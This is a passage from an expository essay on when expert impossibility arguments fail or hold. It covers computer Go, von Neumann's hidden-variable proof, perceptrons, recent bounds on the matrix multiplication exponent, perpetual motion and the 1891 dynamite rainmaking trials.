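Newer programs are narrowing this gap. BioEmu, which a Microsoft team published in 2025, generates thousands of shapes for a protein in an hour and estimates how much of its time the protein spends in each. But the shapes have no order in time, so researchers still can't read a folding pathway or speed from them.

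### The Go tree

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, put the number of legal moves at about 250 a turn and the length of a game at about 150 turns. The number of possible games is then

250¹⁵⁰ = 10^(150 × 2.398) ≈ 10³⁶⁰

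The same paper gives chess 35 possible moves a turn over 80 turns, or more than 10¹²³ sequences of moves. That is also far too many to check, yet IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The size of the full tree therefore cannot be what kept computers from winning at Go.

Deep Blue looked about 12 moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, and used a formula to score the positions it reached. It also pruned the tree. Once a program finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it can skip everything else that follows from that move. At best, this reduces 35¹² positions to 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion. At Deep Blue's speed of 200 million positions a second, that takes 9 seconds. The same search in Go has to cover 250⁶ positions, or 2.4 × 10¹⁴, and takes two weeks. That is far too slow for a tournament, but a computer 130,000 times as fast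 would finish in 9 seconds too.

Scoring the positions was harder. A chess program can score a position fairly well by adding up the pieces, with 1 point for a pawn and 9 for a queen. Go stones are all alike, and a stone is worth something only if its group will survive. IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) estimates that working out whether one group will survive can take a search of 1,000 to 1,000,000 positions. A typical game has more than ten such groups, and the survival of one can depend on another.

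David Fotland, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, called brute-force searching "completely and utterly worthless for Go" in The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997). He thought a program had to play "smart like a person". His own program recognised about 1,100 patterns of stones and considered only 5 or 10 moves a turn. But Go experts find it hard to put into words what they see on a board, and programs built on handwritten knowledge stayed weak for years.

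### Random games, then neural networks

In 2006 the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom described a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which needs no scoring formula. To judge a position, the program plays random legal moves for both sides until the game is over, when anyone can count the score. It does this thousands of times and records how often each side wins. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, go*, divide each round into four steps:

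1. Follow the tree from the current position to one at its edge, mostly along moves that have done well so far, but sometimes along moves with few trials.
2. Play a random game from there to the end.
3. Add the result to the tally of every position on the path, and discard the game.
4. Add one new position to the tree.

The tree grows deeper under moves that look good. At the end, the program normally chooses the move with the most wins, even if another has a higher win rate. A move that won 65,000 of 100,000 random games is a safer choice than one that won 7 of 10, because its 65 per cent win rate has a standard error of 0.15 points, while the other's 70 per cent has a standard error of 14 points.

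Choosing Go moves by random trials worked much better than using handwritten rules. In August 2009, the program Fuego, which Schaeffer and Müller had helped to develop, beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's best players, on a small 9-by-9 board. Progress was slower on the full board. In 2013, Coulom's program Crazy Stone beat a professional there, but only with a four-stone head start.

AlphaGo, also from DeepMind, kept the tree search and added two kinds of neural network. The policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability. The team first trained it on 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could predict the player's next move 57 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the best earlier program. A copy of the network then improved by playing against older versions of itself. Without looking ahead, this copy won 85 per cent of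 its games against Pachi, a leading program that ran 100,000 random games for every move.

The value network estimates who will win from a given position. The team's first attempt failed because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised games instead of learning to judge positions. Training it on 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play, largely fixed this.

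In the search, AlphaGo chooses at each step the move with the highest value of *Q* + *u*. *Q* is the move's average result so far. The bonus *u* is proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the probability from the policy network and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried the move. Promising moves therefore get early attention, and the bonus fades as the evidence builds up. A position at the edge of the tree gets the score

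*V* = (1 − λ)*v* + λ*z*

where *v* is the value network's estimate and *z* is the result of one fast simulated game. Giving the two equal weight, with λ at 0.5, worked best.

The policy network narrows the search tree, and the value network makes it shallower. If only 5 of 250 moves are worth considering, looking six moves ahead involves 15,625 sequences instead of 2.4 × 10¹⁴. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat its first professional opponent, the European champion Fan Hui, 5–0, evaluating thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. The next year DeepMind announced a stronger version that had learned entirely by playing against itself.

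### From a hundred years to ten

The best-known forecast about Go came from Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and fan of the game, in the 1997 New York Times article. "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", he said, adding that it might take even longer. Hut did not build Go programs, but people who built game programs also expected a long wait. Their estimates came down as the programs improved.

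| Year | Forecaster | Time expected | Time until the win over Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Piet Hut, astrophysicist | A hundred years, maybe longer | 18½ years |
| 2001 | Jonathan Schaeffer, author of a champion draughts program | Many decades | 14½ years |
| 2007 | Feng-Hsiung Hsu, a designer of Deep Blue | Within 10 years | 8½ years |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom | "Maybe ten years" | 2 years |

Three of the four predictions were too pessimistic, but none was "never", and Coulom added that he did not like to make predictions. Silver and colleagues wrote that experts had thought a win over a professional was "at least a decade away", and Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* repeated the estimate. It matches Coulom's, though a team announcing a victory has an interest in showing that people had thought it difficult.

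Hsu correctly predicted when computers would succeed at Go, but not which method they would use. In his IEEE Spectrum article, he argued that better pruning and a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue would let brute force succeed in Go as it had in chess. He expected Monte Carlo methods to play no significant part. Nobody built his machine, so it remains unknown whether brute force would have been enough.

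The prediction that no Go program would ever trouble the very best players appears in the record only at second hand. Hsu reported that unnamed critics made it after Deep Blue's victory. The New York Times called a $1.4 million prize for beating a human champion perhaps "an impossible dream", but the offer was due to expire in 2000, and nobody won it in time.

Specialists who used the word "impossible" were more careful. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in 2014 that it was "extremely difficult—perhaps impossible—for a program to master the game" by the traditional method of searching and scoring. They limited the claim to that method, and in the same article they predicted that programs using a different one would eventually match the best human players. DeepMind's paper reports one stronger belief, that a good scoring function for Go was "intractable". The value network proved that wrong,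 but the belief concerned only one component of a program, and people who held it could still expect computers to win by other means.

Neither case is a clear example of an expert's impossibility argument later failing. In both, exhaustive search was infeasible and still is. The closure premise was implausible from the start, because proteins already folded and people already played Go well without trying every possibility. It was still reasonable to doubt that a computer could do the same, since nobody had yet shown how.

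In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good wrote that getting a computer to play reasonable Go would require someone to formalise the principles of good strategy "or to design a learning programme". The second approach was the kind that eventually worked. Good expected Go to be harder than chess, and it took nearly 19 years longer.

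## Theorems about one method: hidden variables, perceptrons and matrix multiplication

Levinthal's count of protein shapes was an estimate that better figures could have changed. No new measurement can overturn a correct proof, but one of a theorem's premises may describe a particular method rather than the goal. By the usual account, physicists took a theorem of 1932 as proof that no deeper theory could lie beneath quantum mechanics, and computer scientists took one of 1969 as proof that neural networks in general had little promise. These conclusions were wrong, although the proofs themselves were valid.

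### Von Neumann's additivity assumption

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only probabilities. If an experimenter prepares many electrons in the same way and measures their spin along some direction, each gives +1 or −1 (in suitable units), and the theory predicts only the proportion of each result. A hidden-variable theory would add facts about each electron that determine its result in advance, while keeping the proportions the same. The mathematician John von Neumann published a theorem against such theories in his 1932 book on the foundations of quantum mechanics.

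Quantum mechanics represents every measurable quantity by a mathematical object called an operator, and operators can be added. In every quantum state, the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages:

⟨*A* + *B*⟩ = ⟨*A*⟩ + ⟨*B*⟩

Von Neumann required this additivity to hold for every collection of particles, including an imaginary one in which hidden variables fix every result. In such a collection, every particle gives the same result for a given measurement, so the average equals that result and additivity must also hold for single measurements.

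Let *A* be the spin along the x direction and *B* the spin along z, at right angles to x. Measuring either one gives +1 or −1. Their sum is √2 times the spin along the diagonal between them, so measuring the sum gives +√2 or −√2. But two numbers that are each +1 or −1 can only add up to 2, 0 or −2. No set of fixed results can obey the rule, so no hidden-variable theory can either.

The proof is correct, but it is strange to require single results to obey the rule. Nobody can measure both spins of one electron at once. To measure the diagonal spin, the experimenter has to turn the magnet to a third position. This is a different experiment, and its result need not be the sum of what the other two would have given. As *John Bell and the Nature of the Quantum World* (2014) explains, quantum mechanics guarantees additivity only for averages.

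A toy theory shows the difference. Suppose all the electrons are prepared with their spin along the diagonal, and each also carries a hidden number λ, spread evenly between −1 and 1. A measurement at an angle θ to the diagonal gives +1 when λ is less than cos θ, and −1 otherwise. The probability of +1 is then (1 + cos θ)/2, exactly as in quantum mechanics. For x and z the angle is 45 degrees and cos θ is 0.707, so about 85 per cent of the electrons would give +1 in either direction and the other 15 per cent would give −1 in either. Each electron's two results add up to 2 or −2, never to √2, but the average of these sums is 0.854 × 2 − 0.146 × 2 = 1.41, which is √2. Additivity therefore holds on average but not for any individual electron. John Bell, a physicist at the CERN laboratory in Geneva, published a more general version of this example in 1966.

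### Bohm's counterexample and the argument about what von Neumann meant

Grete Hermann, a mathematician and philosopher, had objected in 1935, but hardly anyone noticed. She wrote that von Neumann had assumed, "without justification, a statement equivalent to the thesis to be proven". According to the 2018 paper *Homer nodded*, she left open whether he had begged the question or overlooked an obvious objection.

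In 1952 David Bohm published a working hidden-variable theory, which completed an idea that Louis de Broglie had presented in 1927. In it a particle of mass *m* always has a definite position, and the quantum wave ψ steers it with velocity

*v* = (ħ/*m*) Im(∇ψ/ψ)

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and Im takes the imaginary part. If the starting positions follow the usual quantum probabilities, they go on doing so, and the theory gives the same statistics as ordinary quantum mechanics for particles well below the speed of light.

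The theorem does not rule out Bohm's theory because, in that theory, a spin result depends on the electron and the apparatus together. Physicists call this contextuality. For example, if an electron with equal chances of spin up and spin down starts in the upper half of the beam, it leaves the magnet upwards, which counts as spin up. If the magnet is reversed, the same electron from the same starting point still leaves upwards, but this now counts as spin down.

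The theorem remained respected for years afterwards. *No-Go Theorems* (Dardashti, 2021) collects verdicts on it ranging from "rather decisive" (the physicists Josef Jauch and Constantin Piron, 1963) to "not merely false but foolish" (Bell, in a later interview). In 1982 Bell said he hoped de Broglie would continue to inspire people who suspect that impossibility proofs prove "lack of imagination".

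Von Neumann may have claimed much less than this. In *Von Neumann's impossibility proof*, Dieks (2017) argues that he never ruled out hidden variables altogether. On this reading, he showed that a hidden-variable theory has to give up the principle that operators represent physical quantities, and so must differ in structure from quantum mechanics. Bohm's theory does differ in this way. Dieks reports that leading physicists pointed this out in the 1950s and did not conclude that Bohm had refuted von Neumann. Hermann had concluded that the formalism of quantum mechanics could not by itself exclude hidden variables. Dieks describes a shorthand note in which she recorded her surprise that the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, in a letter, did not object to her conclusion.

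Either way, the theorem is a correct route limit, and the dispute is about who added the closure premise. If Dieks is right, von Neumann said what his theorem covered, as Abbe did for his theory in 1873. Jauch and Piron's remark still shows that some competent physicists read the theorem as covering every hidden-variable theory.

### What a no-go theorem licenses

Physicists call such results no-go theorems, and Dardashti's main example comes from particle physics. In the 1960s physicists hoped to merge external symmetries, such as shifts and rotations in space and time, with internal symmetries, which exchange types of particle, such as the proton and the neutron. Merging them might have explained why the proton and neutron differ slightly in mass, and it would have put particles of different spin into one family.

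In 1964 W. D. McGlinn proved that, under certain conditions, the two sorts of symmetry can coexist but not mix. Lochlainn O'Raifeartaigh weakened the conditions the next year, and in 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved a version general enough to end nearly all work on mixing them. They listed five conditions, including one on the number of particle types below any given mass and another requiring that particles scatter off each other at almost all energies.

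Between 1971 and 1974, three groups mixed the symmetries despite the theorems. The theorems had all described symmetries by Lie algebras, in which two operations *A* and *B* combine as *AB* − *BA*. The new theories, now called supersymmetric, also use *AB* + *BA*. The five conditions did not include the use of Lie algebras, because everyone had taken it for granted. Each theorem had looked more general than the one before, but none had relaxed this assumption.

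Dardashti concludes from such cases that physicists have often drawn the wrong lesson from no-go theorems. Such a theorem shows that a goal conflicts with a set of assumptions, including the mathematics used to express them. The goal or at least one of the assumptions must be given up, but the theorem doesn't determine which. To give up the goal, a physicist needs independent reasons to trust every assumption in the set, including unstated ones. Without those reasons, the theorem is better used as a tool for developing theories.

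Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch (2023), in *Haag as a How-To Theorem*, develop this into advice. They compare a theorem's assumptions to the dials of a combination lock. The theorem shows that one setting fails, and people can use the list of dials to decide what to turn next. One of their examples is Arrow's 1951 theorem that no voting rule can meet a short list of fairness conditions when there are three or more options. If three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A, so majority voting produces a cycle. Arrow assumed voters may rank the options in any order. If the options instead lie on a scale, such as how much oil drilling to allow in a forest, and every voter likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite, nobody ranks the middle one last. The cycle then cannot arise, and majority voting works with an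 odd number of voters.

This is good advice, but supersymmetry is an awkward example. Dardashti found that none of the three groups was trying to evade the Coleman-Mandula theorem, and that the groups' first papers did not mention it. A better example is Bell, who worked out which premise Bohm had dropped, noticed that distant particles influence each other instantly in Bohm's theory, and asked whether every such theory must share this feature. His 1964 theorem showed that it must, given certain premises. The standard test combines the results of measurements on two distant particles into one number. Any theory without such influences gives at most 2, while quantum mechanics reaches 2√2, or about 2.83.

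Laudisa (2013), in *Against the 'No-Go' Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics*, notes that Bell had faulted the earlier proofs for requiring hidden variables not only to give the right measurable results but to have "certain other properties as well". Laudisa thinks that several later theorems have the same fault. Even Bell's theorem has a premise that people can try to replace. Catani, van der Schaaf and Barbosa (2026), in *Bell's go theorem*, reject the assumption that the hidden facts determine the results of all possible measurements at once, and they construct models that match several quantum results without any influence at a distance. A serious drawback is that a law of ordinary probability fails in these models. The models can also reach 4 in the test, so they do not yet explain why the limit in nature is 2.83.

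### Perceptrons

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. Its central part is a threshold unit, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. A simple correction rule finds suitable weights whenever any exist.

For some tasks none exist. Exclusive-or is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and no weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ produce it:

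1. Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so θ ≥ 0.
2. Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, and so must 0 and 1. So *w*₁ > θ and *w*₂ > θ, which makes *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2θ ≥ θ.
3. Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ θ, which contradicts line 2.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved far more than this in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). They put a layer of fixed detectors in front of the threshold unit and let each detector compute anything from the points of a picture that it looks at. They showed that such a machine can tell whether the number of black points is odd only if at least one detector looks at every point.

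Shuffling the points leaves the answer unchanged, so the proof averages the weights over all possible shuffles. The total then becomes a polynomial in the number of black points, with a degree no higher than the number of points that a detector sees. For a picture of *n* points, the polynomial has to be above the threshold at every odd number of black points and at or below it at every even number. It therefore crosses the threshold *n* times, which requires a degree of at least *n*. Exclusive-or is the case of two points.

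A second layer of threshold units removes the difficulty. One unit fires if at least one input is 1, another fires if both are, and an output unit subtracts the second from the first. Minsky and Papert knew this, and Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of threshold units can compute any logical function. The open question was how to train such a network, because the correction rule requires each unit's correct output, which is unknown for units in the middle.

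The book's claim about training is a conjecture, not a theorem. Minsky and Papert saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues would carry over to versions with several layers. They called it an important research problem to explain or reject "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile".

Backpropagation solved the training problem well enough. It replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight changes the final error a little. If a weight *w* feeds a middle unit with output *h*, the error *E* responds at the rate

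∂*E*/∂*w* = (∂*E*/∂*h*)(∂*h*/∂*w*)

and ∂*E*/∂*h* follows from the same quantities one layer further on. The program works backwards from the output, finds the rate for every weight, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Paul Werbos described the method in 1974. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986, and among the tasks their group taught to layered networks was exclusive-or.

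Minsky and Papert had hoped for a guarantee like the one for the single unit. Backpropagation has none, because training can get stuck, but it turned out to work well anyway. In a new edition in 1988 they were still unconvinced, and argued that success on small problems did not show that the method would work on large ones. That was a fair point about the evidence of the time, but today's language models, which have billions of weights, are trained with backpropagation.

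The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, argued in 1996 that neural network research was already in trouble before the book came out. Researchers had failed to train layered networks, and money was moving to rival approaches to artificial intelligence. On his account, the book gave a mathematical justification for a decision that others were already making. In the popular story, the book itself stopped the research for more than a decade. The book's effect is hard to separate from the field's existing problems because Minsky and Papert's results had circulated for several years before they published them. Papert later admitted that some hostility had gone into the work.

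### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Researchers studying matrix multiplication have carefully distinguished limits on particular methods from limits on what any method can achieve, and since November 2026 they have had both kinds.

An *n*-by-*n* matrix is a square table of numbers. Each entry in the product of two such matrices combines a row of the first with a column of the second, which takes *n* multiplications. There are *n*² entries, so the schoolbook method takes *n*³ multiplications. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is roughly the smallest power of *n* that any method can achieve. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) defines it precisely as the infimum of all τ for which *O*(*n*^τ) arithmetic operations are enough.

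In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. The method also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so one can split a large matrix into quarters, split those again, and save an eighth of the multiplications each round. For *n* = 1,024, which takes ten rounds, the count falls from 8¹⁰, about 1.07 billion, to 7¹⁰, about 282 million. This gives ω ≤ log₂ 7, or about 2.81.

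The exponent cannot be less than 2, since there are *n*² entries to write down. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2, though they had little evidence. "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful", the computer scientist Chris Umans told Quanta Magazine (2021).

### The laser method and the 2015 barrier

Strassen's laser method, from 1987, starts from a computation that is cheaper than it looks. Take inputs *x*₀ to *x*_q and *y*₀ to *y*_q, and ask for the *q* sums *x*₀*y*ᵢ + *x*ᵢ*y*₀. The direct way takes 2*q* multiplications. But

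(*x*₀ + ε*x*ᵢ)(*y*₀ + ε*y*ᵢ) = *x*₀*y*₀ + ε(*x*₀*y*ᵢ + *x*ᵢ*y*₀) + ε²*x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ

Subtracting *x*₀*y*₀, dividing by ε and letting ε shrink towards zero leaves only the wanted sum. The *q* sums take *q* + 1 multiplications in all, one for each sum and one for *x*₀*y*₀. The error from ε can be removed without affecting the exponent.

Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, explains what Strassen did next. Each sum has two halves, and each half belongs to a small matrix product. Combining the computation with two copies in which the inputs and outputs trade places costs (*q* + 1)³ multiplications, and the result looks like a 2-by-2 matrix product whose entries are *q*-by-*q* matrices. If it really were a product of matrices of size 2*q*, then

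(2*q*)^ω ≤ (*q* + 1)³

It is not, because the label *i* is a column number in one half and a row number in the other, so the blocks do not fit together.

The laser method therefore gives up on fitting them together. It repeats the construction many times over and discards blocks until the remaining ones have no variables in common. Of the 8 blocks per repetition in the 2-by-2 pattern, this leaves about 4, so that

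4*q*^ω ≤ (*q* + 1)³

With *q* at 5, this becomes 5^ω ≤ 54, and ω is below 2.479.

In 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd lowered the bound to 2.376 with a refined laser method and a better starting computation, or tensor. Over the next 36 years, researchers lowered it to 2.371177 by analysing the Coppersmith–Winograd tensors in ever more detail. In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall explained the slow progress by proving that a broad class of such analyses could never give a bound below 2.3078. The title of their paper, *Fast Matrix Multiplication: Limitations of the Coppersmith-Winograd Method*, names the method they studied.

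### How the 9/4 bound got past the barrier

In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by AI. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, counts 722 in the first batch. One of them proves that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25.

Li traces the advance to a single step, which he calls the untwisting lemma. If several clashing blocks are copies of one computation apart from their labels, then in the long run they can do the work of one larger matrix product after all. The argument goes roughly like this:

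1. Combine *q* clashing blocks with a helper, the multiplication of two polynomials in *t* in which one ignores all powers from *t*^(2*q*) upwards. A trick like the one with ε does the helper's work with 2*q* multiplications.
2. The helper attaches a power of *t* to every shared output. Scaling the variables removes all the powers but one for each block, and a different one for each, so the blocks no longer share outputs. At least *q* copies of each block survive, and these fit together into the larger product.
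3. So 2*q* runs of the clashing computation do the work of *q* runs of the larger product, or two runs for one.
4. Apply the same argument to *r* repetitions of the computation at once. The loss is still only a factor of 2, now spread over *r* repetitions, and 2^(1/*r*) approaches 1 as *r* grows.

The inequality that Strassen could not use in 1987 is therefore true. For *q* = 3 it becomes 6^ω ≤ 64, which gives an upper bound on ω of about 2.3211. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* that this simple calculation already beats every bound researchers had obtained from the Coppersmith–Winograd tensors.

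The 2015 barrier does not apply to the new proof, even though Step 2 is the laser method itself. The barrier covers proofs that choose a fixed set of variables and then remove terms from the starting tensor. The new proof adds a helper from outside, uses an algebraic identity that mixes variables to limit the extra computation, and cancels that computation afterwards. An earlier OpenAI manuscript used the same idea on one of the Coppersmith–Winograd tensors and got below 2.258, well under the barrier. The proof counts as a new route by the test of whether the original reason still applies after the change, although most of its parts are old.

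To reach 9/4, OpenAI's proof starts from polynomial multiplication, which is cheap. Two polynomials with *a* coefficients each take only 2*a* − 1 multiplications, because one can evaluate both at 2*a* − 1 points, multiply the values and reconstruct the answer. Doğan and colleagues define a quantity *P*(*a*, *b*) that measures how much matrix multiplication one can extract from multiplying polynomials of lengths *a* and *b*. It satisfies two rules:

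- 2*P*(*a*, *b*) ≥ *P*(*a*, *b* − 1) + *P*(*a*, *b* + 1), so each extra coefficient adds no more than the one before.
- *P*(*a*, 4*a* − 1) ≥ 3*P*(*a*, *a*).

The second rule implies that lengthening one polynomial by about 3*a* coefficients adds at least 2*P*(*a*, *a*). The first rule implies that the earliest of these coefficients adds at least the average, about (2/3)*P*(*a*, *a*)/*a*. Lengthening both polynomials by one coefficient therefore adds at least twice that, (4/3)*P*(*a*, *a*)/*a*, so *P*(*a*, *a*) grows at least as fast as *a*^(4/3). The computation needed for the multiplication limits *P*(*a*, *a*) to (2*a* − 1)^(3/ω). For large *a* only the powers matter, so 4/3 ≤ 3/ω, and ω ≤ 9/4.

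OpenAI's proof does not construct an algorithm. Pass provided one by the end of the month, but its constants are so large that nobody will run it. Several others found new proofs, including Filmus, who had helped prove the 2015 barrier.

### A barrier at the true value

On 22 October, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, proved a barrier for the new method too. They listed its ingredients and the rules for combining them, then constructed a function *F* that assigns a number to every computation the method can handle. No permitted step can increase this number. *F* equals *r* for a set of *r* separate multiplications and *n*^(9/4) for *n*-by-*n* matrix multiplication. Any derivation from these ingredients therefore needs at least *n*^(9/4) separate multiplications to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices.

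Like the 2015 barrier, this one does not rule out other ingredients. Amanov and colleagues worked out which inequality a new ingredient would have to violate to help. A more general barrier, which had ruled out an exponent of 2 for the older tensors, does not apply to long polynomials. Given the fate of the 2015 result, one might have expected another clever step to bring the exponent below 9/4 as well.

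On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the result. Any arithmetic circuit, meaning any sequence of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions, needs at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices, however many additions it uses. For matrices with a million rows, that is about 16 trillion. Earlier lower bounds grew only like *n*², and the 2.5*n*² bound that Maier mentions gives 2.5 trillion.

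The proof assumes that some circuit has an exponent below 9/4 and derives a contradiction. Such a circuit would make it possible to repeatedly compress networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. A separate theorem sets a minimum on the resources these networks need, and repeated compression would push them below it. The argument doesn't depend on how the circuit works, so it covers circuits nobody has thought of. OpenAI also formalised the value of the exponent in the proof checker Lean for circuits without division, which give the same exponent.

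| Result | What it covers | Lowest exponent it allows | Compared with the true 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 barrier | A broad class of laser-method analyses of the Coppersmith–Winograd tensors | 2.3078 | Above |
| General barrier for the same tensors | Any way of extracting matrix products from them, including untwisting | 2.16805 | Below |
| October 2026 barrier | The listed polynomial ingredients and rules | 2.25 | Equal |
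| November 2026 lower bound | Every arithmetic circuit | 2.25 | Equal |

All four theorems are correct. The first three limit what a certain kind of proof can establish, so the numbers in them can be above, below or equal to the true exponent, and the proofs don't show which. Only the fourth, a lower bound, limits the algorithms themselves. Before 24 November, a mathematician who concluded from the October barrier that no algorithm could beat 9/4 would have been right, but with no better reason than someone who concluded in 2015 that no algorithm could beat 2.3078.

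Maier suggests that the lower bound explains why decades of work stalled near 2.37. The lower bound explains why nobody reached 2, but the work stalled 0.12 above the true value because of the method.

A lower bound also applies only within its model of computation. This one covers exact arithmetic on the entries of the matrices, but not approximate answers or programs that work on the individual binary digits of the numbers. Programmers also use matrix multiplication as a step in solving other problems, such as finding triangles in a network, and Maier notes that those problems may have better algorithms that don't use it. Extending the bound from "every arithmetic circuit" to "every computer program" again requires a closure premise, and the same gap matters for the theorems about transformers, the networks behind today's language models.

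## Cases where the verdict of impossibility has held

The lower bound on matrix multiplication covers circuits that nobody has thought of yet, and the verdict against perpetual motion likewise covers machines that nobody has thought of yet. Sceptics have so far also been right to doubt that explosions can bring rain, that gold can be made at a profit, that hundreds of blood tests can be run on blood from a pricked finger, and that molecular assemblers can be built, but some of their reasons are much weaker.

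### Perpetual motion

Around 1230 the French draughtsman Villard de Honnecourt drew a wheel with seven hinged mallets round its rim. He hoped more of them would always hang on the falling side, so the wheel would turn by itself. Later inventors tried weights on folding arms, which reach further from the axle on the way down than on the way up. The outer weights pull harder, but at any moment there are fewer of them, and the two effects cancel. This calculation rules out one family of wheels, but a critic needs a new calculation for designs that use magnets, floats or a siphon.

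Energy conservation deals with all of them together. Draw an imaginary closed surface round the machine.

1. The energy stored inside changes only when energy crosses the surface, so *E*(after) − *E*(before) = *E*(in) − *E*(out).
2. A machine that works in cycles returns to its starting condition, so over a full cycle *E*(after) = *E*(before).
3. So *E*(out) = *E*(in), and if nothing goes in, nothing comes out.

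A machine that never returns to its starting condition can run for a while on its internal store of energy, but that store is finite. None of these steps depends on what is inside the surface, so the argument needs no closure premise.

The wording of the goal still matters. In the 1760s the London jeweller James Cox exhibited a clock that wound itself from changes in air pressure, which he called a perpetual motion. It worked because it drew energy from outside. Energy conservation would also allow a ship to run by cooling the sea, since a tonne of seawater gives up over a kilowatt-hour for each degree it cools. But the second law of thermodynamics rules this out. An engine that takes in heat at temperature *T*ₕ and releases some at *T*꜀ can turn at most 1 − *T*꜀/*T*ₕ of the incoming heat into work, and that fraction is zero if the ship has nothing colder than the sea.

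Physicists believe in energy conservation because of experiments, and some experiments seemed to contradict it. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium gives out enough heat every hour to melt more than its own weight of ice, with no visible source. The source turned out to be energy stored in the nucleus. Later, electrons from radioactive decay came out with less energy than the nuclei had lost, and Niels Bohr was ready to accept that energy is conserved only on average. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an unseen particle carried off the rest. Physicists first detected that particle, the neutrino, in 1956.

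The French Academy of Sciences stopped examining perpetual motion machines in 1775, long before anyone stated the law of conservation of energy in its general form. In the same resolution it refused to examine any more attempts to square the circle, trisect the angle or double the cube, although mathematicians did not prove those three impossible until the nineteenth century. It was right about all four. Its members knew enough mechanics to doubt perpetual motion, but they rejected attempts to square the circle mainly because so many had failed.

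### Rain from dynamite

Newcomb was one of the scientists who called a government attempt to make rain with explosives absurd. In 1901 he recalled that the public had ridiculed these "incredulous scientists" for it. The experiment grew out of an 1871 book in which Edward Powers, a former Civil War general, listed battles that were followed by rain. According to Smithsonian magazine's *When the U.S. Government Tried to Make It Rain by Exploding Dynamite*, Congress provided $7,000 and assigned the work to the Forestry Division, which did not want it. Robert Dyrenforth, a patent lawyer, took charge instead.

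Newcomb made the physical objection in an 1891 essay, *Can We Make It Rain?* For rain to form, water vapour has to condense into cloud droplets, and the droplets have to gather into drops heavy enough to fall. In the open air, vapour condenses only when it cools. An explosion squeezes the air for a hundredth of a second or less, which warms it slightly, and then the air springs back.

Newcomb also estimated how far an exploding bomb moves the air. A bomb that produces five or six cubic yards of gas pushes the surrounding air outwards. A quarter of a mile away, that push is spread over a sphere with an area of about two million square metres, so the air there shifts by less than a ten-thousandth of an inch, or about two thousandths of a millimetre. He invited doubters to stand in the steam from a kettle, clap their hands and see whether any drops fell.

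Newcomb rejected the idea that explosions could bring rain by setting off a change for which the air was ready. He argued that ten seconds after the last explosion the air was as it had been before, yet the rain came hours later, so moist air must have arrived from somewhere the sound had never reached. Any gust of wind also moves air much further than a distant bomb does.

Dyrenforth's team began firing on 17 August 1891 at a ranch near Midland, Texas. A little rain fell twelve hours later. On 21 August they set off 156 pounds of explosive as a cold front moved in, and mist followed. After the last round, on 25 August, Dyrenforth reported a heavy rainstorm to the north at three in the morning. Nobody measured it, and other observers called it "nothing but a sprinkle". *Rainmaking*, an encyclopedia article on the Great Plains, reports that Dyrenforth earned the nickname "General Dryhenceforth"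 and that no rain fell.

George Curtis, the expedition's meteorologist, wrote in an article excerpted in *Rain-Making* that the experiment had "utterly failed" to show that explosions could produce a storm or a measurable rain. The trials took place in the rainy season, and according to Smithsonian magazine, forecasters had predicted rain for those days. Generals prefer to fight on dry days, which probably explains the pattern in Powers's book.

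Before these results were widely known, the London Review of Reviews' *How We Made Rain* mocked Newcomb's article as an example of scientists proving impossible something "which has already been done". People were already citing the overturned cases against sceptics, including Newcomb, who was right in this case.

Newcomb claimed in his essay only that sound could not make it rain. He included no closure premise, and wrote "I am not going to maintain that we can never make it rain". He suggested that if battles did bring rain, the smoke must have been responsible, by supplying nuclei on which cloud droplets could gather. In the same essay he was encouraging about Maxim's flying machine, which makes his verdict on flight ten years later look stranger.

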